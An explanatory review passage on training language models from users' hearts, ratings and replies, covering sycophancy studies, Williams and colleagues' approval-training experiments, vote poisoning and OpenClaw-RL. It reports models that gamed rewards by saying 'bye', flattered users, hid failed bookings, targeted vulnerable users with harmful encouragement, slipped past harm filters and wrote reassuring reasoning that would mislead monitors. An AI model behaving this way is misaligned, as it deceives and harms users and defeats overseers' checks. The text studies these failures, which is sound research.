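Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while P[Love] had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and the update used the best-scoring one, with a KL penalty. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights balanced three separate tasks, unlike in the restaurant example, where both rewards score the same answer. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from live users.

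| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts became 9.7% more common at the lower weight and 28% more common at the higher one. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 1% to 19% and from 19% to 37%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The tone also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks.

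Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula has no natural zero, but the difference between two scores is easier to interpret. If the scores are on the usual scale, a difference of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the version trained without hearts to the one that gave hearts the most weight about 56% of the time. That loss is modest, but the gain was only about 280 hearts per million messages.

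At the higher weight, the model started to say goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish or just "ok", it could answer "Bye!" several times in a row. Users often give a heart when they end a conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to have one. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at the lower weight and describe that version as free of visible reward hacking, but it did reply to one user's greeting by ending the conversation. It also said "bye" nearly three times as often as the version trained without hearts, and at both weights the model asked about half as many follow-up questions.

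A more accurate reward model might not have prevented this, because people give hearts for reasons other than quality. P[Love] still predicted hearts fairly well after training. Its average score rose by about 18% at the lower weight and 33% at the higher one, and both figures lie within the confidence intervals for the real increase in hearts.

Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. In the restaurant example, training could ignore approval for any answer scoring below 0.8 on the primary reward. The flattering answer would then stay at 0.6 and lose to the honest one, whatever weight the heart reward has. This depends on the primary reward detecting flattery, which is difficult when the person asking knows much more about the situation than the judge.

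The paper doesn't measure whether the more cheerful versions agreed with false claims more often, though other research suggests they might. According to The Indian Express' *Your AI buddy is a sycophant, not a friend*, a study published in Nature in 2026 found that making language models warmer could substantially increase how often they validated users' incorrect beliefs.

### Do people prefer answers that take their side?

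*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) measured how often chatbots take the user's side and how people respond to this. The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and open models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They used a language model to judge whether each response explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

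According to the paper, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more than people did on 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. The 48 is probably a number of percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. That would put the models' average at about 87%, compared with 39% for people. If the figure is instead a relative increase, as the wording suggests, the models' average would be about 58%.

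The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts where the community had decided that the writer was. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. In an example Cheng gives in KIOS's *AI's a suck up*, someone had left rubbish in a park that had no bins. Reddit users thought he should have taken it home, but a model told him that he had done his best. The researchers also tested the models on 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal actions. Among responses that took a clear position, 47% endorsed the action. A typical model took a clear position on only about 1,430 statements, so the share of all responses that endorsed something harmful was much lower.

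Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects on users. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half the chatbots endorsed the user's actions, about as often as leading commercial models do, and half did not. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated its responses 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. They also had more trust in its competence and honesty. But they felt 25% more in the right about the conflict and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had talked to the non-sycophantic chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had talked to the sycophantic one.

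The other two experiments used imagined conflicts and showed the same pattern, with larger effects on people's judgement of themselves. In one, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People rated the supposed AI lower, but its sycophancy influenced them just as much.

If participants had rated these chats with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise would probably have received better ratings. An average difference of half a point on a seven-point scale is small for one user, but a model trained on millions of ratings can learn from it. Experiments with simulated users have also produced models that manipulate only the few users on whom manipulation works, and an average can hide this.

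Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings, though, so their claim that such training has probably already made models more sycophantic is an inference. Participants got either endorsement or disapproval, with no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore don't show whether people would like a tactful answer that disagrees with them as much as a flattering one. All the participants were English speakers living in the United States, and people elsewhere may react differently.

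### User reactions and sycophancy in 2026

Outsiders know little about how the large laboratories use such reactions now. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, has a section on data and training that describes reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but mentions neither thumbs data nor reward weights. This also matters for personal agents, because the same model powers "dots", the always-on agents that OpenAI added to the report in late September. Cursor has disclosed more about its own live training. The companies whose models Cheng and colleagues tested didn't comment directly on the study, according to Fortune (2026).

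Leaving users' reactions out of training wouldn't by itself remove sycophancy. Anthropic concluded in a 2024 paper, which Fortune quotes, that people's preference judgements probably cause part of it, and paid annotators make such judgements too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 saved versions of open models from five model families, taken at different stages of training. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. That further training starts with imitation of example answers, so this behaviour may appear before training uses anyone's preferences.

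OpenAI's models seem to have become less sycophantic since the incident. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists a sycophancy score of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main version of its successor, GPT-5. In early tests on live users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. Both pages are second-hand listings that don't describe the test conversations, so the direction of the change is more informative than its exact size.

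Current models do worse in longer conversations. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who kept pressing for agreement over five messages, and another model graded the whole conversation. The eight models tested tended to drift towards agreement as the pressure continued. They probably give in less often in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one that had already made a model fail.

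*SPINE* (2026) also tests models under sustained pressure and counts a collapse only if the model started with the correct answer. All the models collapsed more often as the conversation went on. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest collapse rates among the commercial models.

The evidence on whether sycophancy is declining overall is mixed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations. Newer models had been slightly more sycophantic than older ones since 2024, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136). The Russian magazine TechInsider reported on a Stanford study which found that almost half of language models' known weaknesses had disappeared, but three had become worse, including agreeing with the user. These results are compatible with the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, since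 one company can reduce a fault that persists in other companies' models.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried telling the models to put accuracy first. The models gave in less, but they became cold. In one of the paper's examples, a user believes that the earth is flat, and his friends have just humiliated him for it. A good answer corrects him and is kind about the humiliation, whereas a cold one only lectures him on physics. Users would probably give the lecture a thumbs-down, but a reward based on those ratings can't show whether they disliked the coldness or the facts.

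## Simulated users: how training for approval produced manipulation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes chatbots trained on the kind of approval that Cheng and colleagues measured, with language models playing the users. The chatbots learned to encourage harmful habits and to lie about failed bookings. When only a few users rewarded such behaviour, a chatbot learned to recognise those users and treated everyone else properly.

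The models are old and small by current standards. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in April 2024, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters.

### Learning from a single thumbs-up

DPO needs a preferred and a rejected answer to the same request, but a user who gives a thumbs-up has usually seen only one answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this kind of feedback, called Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. It needs only a good or bad label for each answer, and the labelled answers can come from unrelated conversations. The method is named after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

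KTO starts from how much training has changed an answer's probability:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

It compares this change with a reference point $z$, the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$, which is the average change over the policy's own answers. In the simplest version, the losses that training tries to lower are

$$\text{good answer: } 1-\sigma\big(\beta(s_\theta - z)\big), \qquad \text{bad answer: } 1-\sigma\big(\beta(z - s_\theta)\big).$$

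Before training, $s_\theta$ and $z$ are both 0, so both losses are 0.5. If $\beta$ is 1 and an answer becomes twice as probable while $z$ stays close to 0, the loss falls to 0.33 for a good answer and rises to 0.67 for a bad one. As the policy moves away from the starting model, $z$ grows, and a good answer's probability has to rise more than the average answer's to keep its loss low. On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did at least as well as DPO.

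Williams and colleagues used KTO in a loop that resembles Cursor's cycle for Composer:

1. The current model holds 160 conversations, each from a different starting situation.
2. A second language model, playing the user, rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The ten conversations with the highest ratings count as thumbs-ups and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-downs. The rest play no part in training.
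4. One pass of KTO on the selected conversations updates the model, and the next round begins.

They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

### Four settings

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: a user describes a temptation, such as gambling or drinking | Support for giving in | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
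| Booking assistance: the agent's booking tool returns an error | Replies that don't mention an error | To hide the failure |
| Action advice: a user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | The user doing it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions: a user's question reveals their views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

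The booking agent is the closest to a personal agent. In one of the starting conversations, a user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton* for his parents' anniversary. The agent calls its search tool, which returns a database connection error. The user sees the agent's messages but not the tool call, and he tends to give a low rating if the agent mentions an error.

Training taught the agent three ways to avoid mentioning a failed booking. It could claim that the booking had succeeded, ask for more details as if it had never called the tool, or make the user doubt whether he wanted to go. The simulated user rated the agent during the conversation, before a real user would have reached the theatre and found he had no tickets. Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked an agent that had simply failed, whereas this agent learned to conceal the failure because doing so raised its ratings.

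The agent's prompt made this easier to learn. According to the prompt, users couldn't see error messages and wouldn't know about an error unless the agent mentioned it, and the agent should handle errors "gracefully". But the model had the same prompt before training and rarely deceived anyone, so the prompt can't explain the change by itself. In all the settings except action advice, the model almost always behaved properly at first, and the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

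### Why training singles out a few users

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. That is plausible for bookings, where users don't see the tool calls, but many people who ask for help with a gambling problem want someone to talk them out of it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users rated encouragement of the habit highly, and the others rated advice against it highly. The model also received notes about each user, as if from a memory of earlier chats. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

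Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. When the researchers gave the model two user profiles that were nearly identical except for their character traits, it encouraged one user and discouraged the other.

Some invented ratings show why the reward favours this:

| The model's behaviour | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
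|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the average rating, so ordinary users' ratings protect them from this behaviour. Those ratings don't protect gameable users, because a model that can tell the groups apart can encourage only the gameable users without losing approval from the rest. Doing so raises the average rating by only 0.1, but it raises ratings in conversations with gameable users by 5 points. Training responds to the larger difference because it adjusts the probability of an answer for each situation.

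How well the model must recognise gameable users depends on how common they are. If a user is gameable with probability $p$, encouragement earns $9p + 2(1-p)$ on average and honesty earns $4p + 8(1-p)$, so encouragement earns more when $p$ is above 6/11, or about 55%. When half of all users are gameable, a weak clue is enough to raise $p$ above that threshold. When only 2% are, the clue has to be about 59 times as common among gameable users as among others. The notes in the experiment were that informative, because the researchers wrote them to separate the groups.

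### Why the benchmarks barely moved

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored the same as the original model. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original.

These tests use quiz questions, poems, arguments and unfinished sentences, with no note describing a vulnerable user, so nothing in them triggers the behaviour. Even a test with a realistic mix of users would show little on average. If the model harmed every gameable user and nobody else, only 2% of conversations would be harmful. OpenAI's launch tests missed GPT-4o's flattery, which affected a far larger share of users.

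The behaviour carried over to new topics within a setting and sometimes to other settings. For example, the model trained on action advice also lied consistently about bookings. To find this kind of targeting, a developer has to test conversations like those in the training data, which outsiders usually can't do.

### Safety data and filters

To reduce the harm, the researchers mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. They used two public datasets of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and split each pair into one good and one bad example for KTO. This had little effect on harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. It improved the benchmark scores, so the model appeared safer than it was for the users it targeted. The safety examples probably taught the model how to answer typical harmful requests,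 but not to stop the harmful behaviour towards gameable users that training still rewarded.

The other remedy was to have a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried filtering with a general instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict limit. They also tried a version that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere.

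In booking assistance, filtering stopped the agent from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The agent instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel to New York in such weather. The filter had access to the tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception, but it let much of this steering through. Users may never find out why the agent talked them out of a trip, whereas they would discover a false confirmation when they arrived without a ticket.

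In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful after training on the borderline cases that remained. This is probably because the highest-rated conversations among those that pass the filter are often the closest to its limit, so each round of training moves the model towards that limit and sometimes past it.

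According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most proposals for training models not to manipulate people have had mixed success or need cumbersome evaluations. Training models to answer truthfully can instead reward deception that is harder to detect.

### Reasons for the rewarded behaviour

Williams and colleagues also prompted a trained therapy model to write out its reasoning before answering, which it hadn't done during training. In one case, a user wants a handbag that costs more than her monthly rent, although she has promised her partner to spend less. The model's reasoning included the goal of convincing her that the purchase was necessary, a plan to use her need for validation, and a claim that this would help her feel good about herself.

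The notes nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding arguments for conclusions they already favour. Reasoning almost never made the model's advice safer. In an extreme case designed to rule out any benefit to the user, it led to safer advice in one of 20 attempts.

The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than the results on behaviour. The prompt told the model to keep asking why it had each goal, which invites elaborate justifications, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Still, a developer who monitored this reasoning for ill intent would often find apparent concern for the user.

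### Do the simulations tell us about real users?

The researchers decided what the simulated users liked. Some gameable users, for example, wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how many people would reward such advice. The researchers also acknowledge that two of the settings are unrealistic, because the booking tool always fails and trying something harmful leads to a good experience.

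Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, and that the 2% result makes the realism of the average user less important, because it is enough if a small minority gives this kind of feedback. This is a good answer, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments make such a minority more plausible, since participants preferred chatbots that took their side. Repeated training on real vulnerable people would be expensive and ethically difficult. As evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on annotators' approval misled them about factual and coding answers.

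Better simulations could help with part of this problem. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from 516 psychotherapy cases and modelled how psychological factors interact to produce a person's responses. Their simulated users also revealed safety failures in long conversations with vulnerable people. Repeating the approval training with such users would be a stronger test than using raters whose taste can be described in one sentence.

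A different objection is that the notes practically told the model whom to exploit. Williams and colleagues tested this with four other versions of therapy talk:

- When the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to exploit gameable users faster than before.
- When there were no notes but the user's first message made the difference fairly clear, it also learned faster.
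- When the first message gave only subtle clues, it struggled to tell the groups apart from one message but managed over two turns.
- When the first messages were identical, it had to find out during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

So the word "gullible" wasn't necessary, and it may have made the model more careful. But half of the users in these versions were gameable. As the 55% threshold shows, weak clues are much more useful in such a population than in one where only 2% are gameable. The experiments show that the model can target a tiny group that has an obvious label, or a large group from subtle clues, but not that it can find a tiny group from subtle clues. However, a personal agent that has read someone's email for a year would have much better clues than a first message provides.

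### A replication with eleven models

The original study found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't specific to Llama. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) then trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the four settings, leaving out booking. Half of the users were gameable, and the feedback was again simulated. The training method was GRPO, which compared five answers to the same message. In the original study, a harmful answer that the model rarely gave could enter training as one of the ten best of 160. GRPO is less likely to reinforce such rare answers, so the model's earlier safety training may restrain it for longer.

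Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more harmful each model became with gameable users than with others. Larger models showed a smaller difference in therapy talk (a rank correlation with size of −0.84, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering) but a greater one in action advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72).

To find the cause, the researchers changed action advice step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the model that it was a therapy chatbot was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. The pattern came close to that of therapy talk only when they also described the vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to be more cautious when told openly that someone is vulnerable, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting a tone that suggests the user wants approval. Writing users' traits into the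 prompt may therefore have made the original therapy experiment easier in one respect and harder in another.

In therapy talk, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, so size alone didn't provide the protection. The researchers also couldn't reliably predict the outcome from a model's behaviour before training. One 4-billion-parameter model showed no targeting for the first half of its training, then overtook two smaller models from the same family.

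Models could sometimes win approval without causing harm. In both advice settings, asking the user questions also raised the ratings, and larger models in therapy talk often earned high ratings with safe answers. These models are no newer than the ones in the original study, and Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether the results apply to frontier models or real human feedback. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments that measured manipulation of real people in the US, the UK and India on public policy, finance and health. Those experiments address how models influence people, not what a model learns when it trains on their approval.

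### Separate adapters and hostile votes

Williams and colleagues expect the effects to get worse if developers train a separate adapter for each user, but they didn't test this. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues, also without an experiment, that a system that knows one person's values and emotional weaknesses can tailor its persuasion to that person and may gradually change what they want.

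Judging by the invented ratings above, the expectation is reasonable. A shared model has to learn which users are gameable before encouragement raises its ratings, but an adapter trained only on a gameable user's ratings doesn't. But one user gives so few ratings that the adapter might learn slowly.

One safety advantage of separate adapters is that a hostile user could corrupt only her own agent, while with a shared model she can affect everyone. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers. They mixed her votes with ordinary feedback and trained models with about 7 billion parameters. In one test, hostile votes made up a tenth of 2,000 examples, and the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model chose a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to 65%. The model's general ability hardly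 changed.

Adding more honest feedback didn't solve the problem. In a test with false financial news, 100 hostile examples still had a clear effect among 10,000 ordinary ones, so the number of hostile votes mattered more than their share. The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. False facts then rarely appeared unless there were thousands of hostile examples, but insecure code appeared in 60% of answers to programming tasks. Developers could limit the votes they accept from each account, but an attacker could get around that by using many accounts.

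## OpenClaw-RL: updating an agent from one user's replies

OpenClaw-RL, a research framework from 2026, uses replies like "you should have checked the file first" to change a personal agent's weights while the user keeps working with the agent. Such replies include what the agent should have done, whereas a thumbs-down only indicates that something was wrong.

The agent is OpenClaw, an open-source program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. It runs on the user's own hardware and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. TechRadar's *What is OpenClaw?* explains that the program can read and write files, browse the web, send messages and run scripts. OpenClaw has no language model of its own, so it sends requests to a model such as Claude and carries out the actions the model chooses. TechRadar's *Qu'est-ce qu'OpenClaw ?*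 reports that conversation histories stay on the user's machine and only the calls to the model leave it. OpenClaw normally adapts to its user through written memory and instruction files, while the model's weights stay the same. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that both kinds of file changed in version 2.0.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenClaw to an open model on a training server. The server answers the agent's requests, collects the exchanges and trains the model on them. Judging and training run separately from answering, so the user doesn't have to wait for either. The personal-agent experiments needed eight GPUs, more than most individuals could run at home, for a model with 4 billion parameters.

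### From a reply to a score and a hint

Suppose the user who is going to Lyon asks when she can check in at her hotel. The agent answers "Check-in usually starts at 3 pm" without opening the booking confirmation on her computer. She replies, "You should have checked the file first."

A judge reads the agent's answer and the user's reply, then votes +1 if the answer seems to have worked, −1 if it seems to have failed and 0 if the reply doesn't make this clear. The system can run the judge several times and use the majority vote, so votes of −1, −1 and 0 give a score of −1. When the agent calls a tool, the judge reads the tool's result instead of a user's reply.

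Wang and colleagues use this score as the reward for GRPO. The user has seen only one answer, so there is no group average to subtract, and the score itself serves as the advantage. A score of −1 lowers the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, including the tokens that were fine.

The judge also decides whether the reply contains information that could have improved the answer. If it does, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Open the booking confirmation before answering questions about it." If the user just says "thanks", the turn gets a score but no hint.

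The judge's published instructions are simple enough for a small model to follow, but they will sometimes produce the wrong score. Every request for a change counts as negative. If the user moves her Friday train because a meeting ran over, the agent gets −1 for a good booking. A tool result without an error counts as positive, so a confirmed booking at a hotel 40 minutes from the venue gets +1.

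The judge's prompt also leaves out everything that happened before the answer. Suppose a booking tool returns an error, the agent tells the user that the booking succeeded, and she thanks it. The judge gives the failed tool call −1 but the false message +1, because its prompt for the message includes only the message and her thanks. Williams and colleagues' booking agent learned to hide errors when its ratings rewarded this. Wang and colleagues report no test for the same behaviour.

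### Learning from a copy that has seen the hint

OpenClaw-RL applies on-policy distillation to hints from the user's replies. In ordinary distillation, a student model imitates text that a teacher model wrote. Here the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to each possible next token, so the student gets corrections where it goes wrong. Cursor used the same method for Composer 2.5.

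The server adds the hint to the original request and runs the model again. This hinted copy, the teacher, goes through the old answer one token at a time instead of writing a new one. At each step, it calculates how probable each possible next token is given the hint.

Write $s$ for the original situation, $h$ for the hint and $y_{<i}$ for the part of the answer before position $i$. The policy that wrote the answer is $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the hinted copy is $\pi_T$. For each token $v$ among the policy's four most probable choices at that position, the system calculates

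$$\Delta_v = \text{clip}\big(\log \pi_T(v \mid s, h, y_{<i}) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(v \mid s, y_{<i}),\; -1,\; 1\big), \qquad A_v = w_v \Delta_v.$$

The clip replaces any value above 1 with 1 and any value below −1 with −1. The weight $w_v$ is the token's share of the four tokens' total probability under the policy, and $A_v$ is the resulting advantage. The table shows invented numbers for the first word of the hotel answer, where "Let" could begin "Let me open the confirmation".

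| First word | Policy | Hinted copy | Log gap | After the clip | Weight | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.63 | −0.44 |
| The | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.51 | −0.51 | 0.26 | −0.13 |
| Hotels | 0.08 | 0.02 | −1.39 | −1.00 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Let | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2.71 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The hint makes "Let" 15 times as probable, a log gap of 2.71, which the clip reduces to 1. "Let" also has a small weight because the policy rarely starts an answer with it. Most of the update comes from making "Check" less probable, which leaves more probability for other openings, including "Let".

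The clip keeps a few extreme gaps from dominating the training. When Wang and colleagues trained a tool-using maths agent without it, the answers kept getting longer, and by the end half of them hit the length limit. With a clip (at 2 instead of 1), a fifth of them did.

The total loss is the sum of the GRPO loss and the distillation loss, with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{distillation}}.$$

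If a turn has no hint, only the first part applies. The model updates after every 16 examples. A further limit removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% or lower it by more than 20% in one update. For "Let", which starts at 0.02, the incentive to go higher ends at about 0.026, so a new habit takes several updates to develop.

### Which hint to use

The judge writes three hints for each suitable reply, and the system keeps the one for which the hinted copy's predictions best match the policy's. At each position in the answer, it counts how many of the policy's four most probable tokens are also among the hinted copy's top four. If the hinted copy's top four in the hotel example are "Let", "Check", "The" and "I", the overlap is 3. The system adds up these counts over the whole answer and keeps the hint with the largest total.

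Wang and colleagues argue that a vague or mistaken hint moves the teacher far from the policy, which makes training unstable. But an uninformative hint could leave the probabilities almost unchanged and so produce a nearly perfect overlap. The method therefore relies on the judge to reject such hints first.

Choosing hints by overlap seems to help. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the agent needed an average of 12.5 sessions to learn its users' preferences when the system chose hints this way, and 16.1 when it chose them at random. Using only the scores took 15.8 sessions, so adding randomly chosen hints gave no benefit.

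The agent also needs fewer sessions when the teacher evaluates several possible tokens. When Wang and colleagues compared the two models only on the token that the policy had written, a 4-billion-parameter agent needed 31.0 sessions. It needed 10.3 when they used the top four tokens and 9.8 when they used the top twenty. This is probably because a low probability for "Check" shows that the word was a poor choice but doesn't show which word would have been better.

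In the main experiments, the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, served as policy, judge and teacher. The feedback comes from the user, but a copy of the agent interprets it. If the model tends to misread sarcasm, for example, the judge will probably misread it too, and training will reinforce the mistake. Judges can also favour outputs similar to their own.

Wang and colleagues tried a larger judge with 8 billion parameters and found almost no difference (12.3 sessions instead of 12.5). They write that the policy was the 4-billion-parameter model, but the baseline figures are identical to those for the 32-billion-parameter one, so it is unclear which they used. The preferences in the experiment were also easy to interpret, so a better judge could not have helped much.

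### An experiment with three simulated users

A larger language model, Qwen3-32B, played three people who used OpenClaw for work on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems:

- A student wanted homework answers that didn't look machine-written, without bold text, numbered lists or boxed results.
- A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading comments of at least 100 tokens.
- A teacher wanted friendly comments with phrases like "well done!"

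Each session covered one task. The user's opening message never revealed their preference, so the agent's first reply could reliably satisfy them only if the agent had learned the preference in earlier sessions. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the first reply was satisfactory in three sessions in a row. They compared OpenClaw-RL with two memory systems, Mem0 and Cognee. The table gives the average number of sessions over five runs.

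| | OpenClaw-RL | Scores only | Hints only | Mem0 | Cognee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all three users | 10.3 | 14.1 | 29.7 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| A separate model for each user | 15.0 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

Combining scores and hints worked much better than using either alone. Hints alone were slow, probably because many replies don't contain one. OpenClaw-RL clearly learned faster than the memory systems only when the three users shared a model. When the model served only one user, the averages were practically equal, and the student's agent learned faster with Mem0 (13.4 sessions) than with OpenClaw-RL (19.2). However, memory systems make every prompt longer, which changing the weights avoids.

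Wang and colleagues suggest that sharing helped because the three users' goals are related. A simpler possible explanation is that the shared model had more data. If the figures count each user's own sessions, the shared model had learned from about 31 sessions by the time each user had completed 10. It also collected the 16 examples for each update about three times as fast. A person with her own private model wouldn't get this extra data.

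The three users' feedback was also unusually easy to combine because they gave the agent different kinds of task. The request itself showed whether the agent should write plain homework, detailed grading or warm comments. If two users gave it the same task but wanted opposite styles, their feedback would conflict unless the model could distinguish between the users.

No real people took part, and the measure of success didn't include whether the maths was right. The preferences concerned only style, tone and length, and a program could check most of them by counting tokens or looking for bold text. The experiment therefore can't show whether OpenClaw-RL would learn something harder to recognise, such as when to ask before spending money.

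### Other people's interests

The simulated student also shows what can go wrong when feedback comes only from the user. A student who hands in machine-written homework benefits if it looks like his own work, but his teacher needs to know who wrote it. In the shared setup, the teacher used the same model, but her feedback covered only the comments the agent wrote for her, so no part of the reward reflected her interest in honest homework.

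The paper describes this user as a student who tries to avoid appearing to rely on AI, but in the published prompt he wants to understand the solution and must not ask the agent to hide its help. In both cases, the agent learns to avoid formatting that might reveal where the homework came from.

The teacher's preference could also conflict with her pupils' interests. In one example, the agent's comment before training was "Correct answer: 189 hours." After training, it wrote five paragraphs of praise with emojis, including "Brilliant work!" The praise did no obvious harm because the answer was correct, but a reward for warm phrases doesn't depend on whether the pupil's work is good.

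Wang and colleagues also warn that, in real use, misleading corrections or malicious instructions could corrupt the model, so they call for stronger filtering of the training data. OpenClaw agents read web pages and emails, where attackers can hide instructions. Because tool results are part of the training signal, these instructions could affect the model's weights as well as the current task. Wang and colleagues raise a privacy problem too, because a model trained on someone's conversations may contain private information that an attacker could try to extract.

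### Rewriting answers after a complaint

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on real conversations, though not while people are using it. The method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), starts from WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. A language model classified about 27% of the users' messages as repeating or refining an earlier request and giving some feedback, and only 1.25% as expressing praise or satisfaction. Written replies therefore contain many more complaints than expressions of approval.

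RLHI has two versions. In the first, the model uses the user's follow-up to rewrite its earlier answer, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The second also works for requests without a follow-up. The model generates 64 answers, a reward model scores them using the user's history, and DPO trains the model to prefer the best to the worst. Both versions represent the user's history as a "persona", a short description of her preferences that a language model writes from her past conversations.

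Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had OpenAI's o3 compare its answers with ChatGPT's original answers for 100 users. The table shows how often o3 preferred the trained model's answer overall when its prompt included a persona.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| New answers written without the user's feedback | 47.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 54.9% |
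| Rewards that ignore the persona | 48.4% |
| Rewards that use the persona | 52.5% |

Both versions of RLHI improved the model considerably, but about two thirds of the gain from rewrites also appeared when the model wasn't given the user's feedback. The feedback added 7.6 percentage points. Using the persona in the reward added 4.1 points compared with an ordinary reward model.

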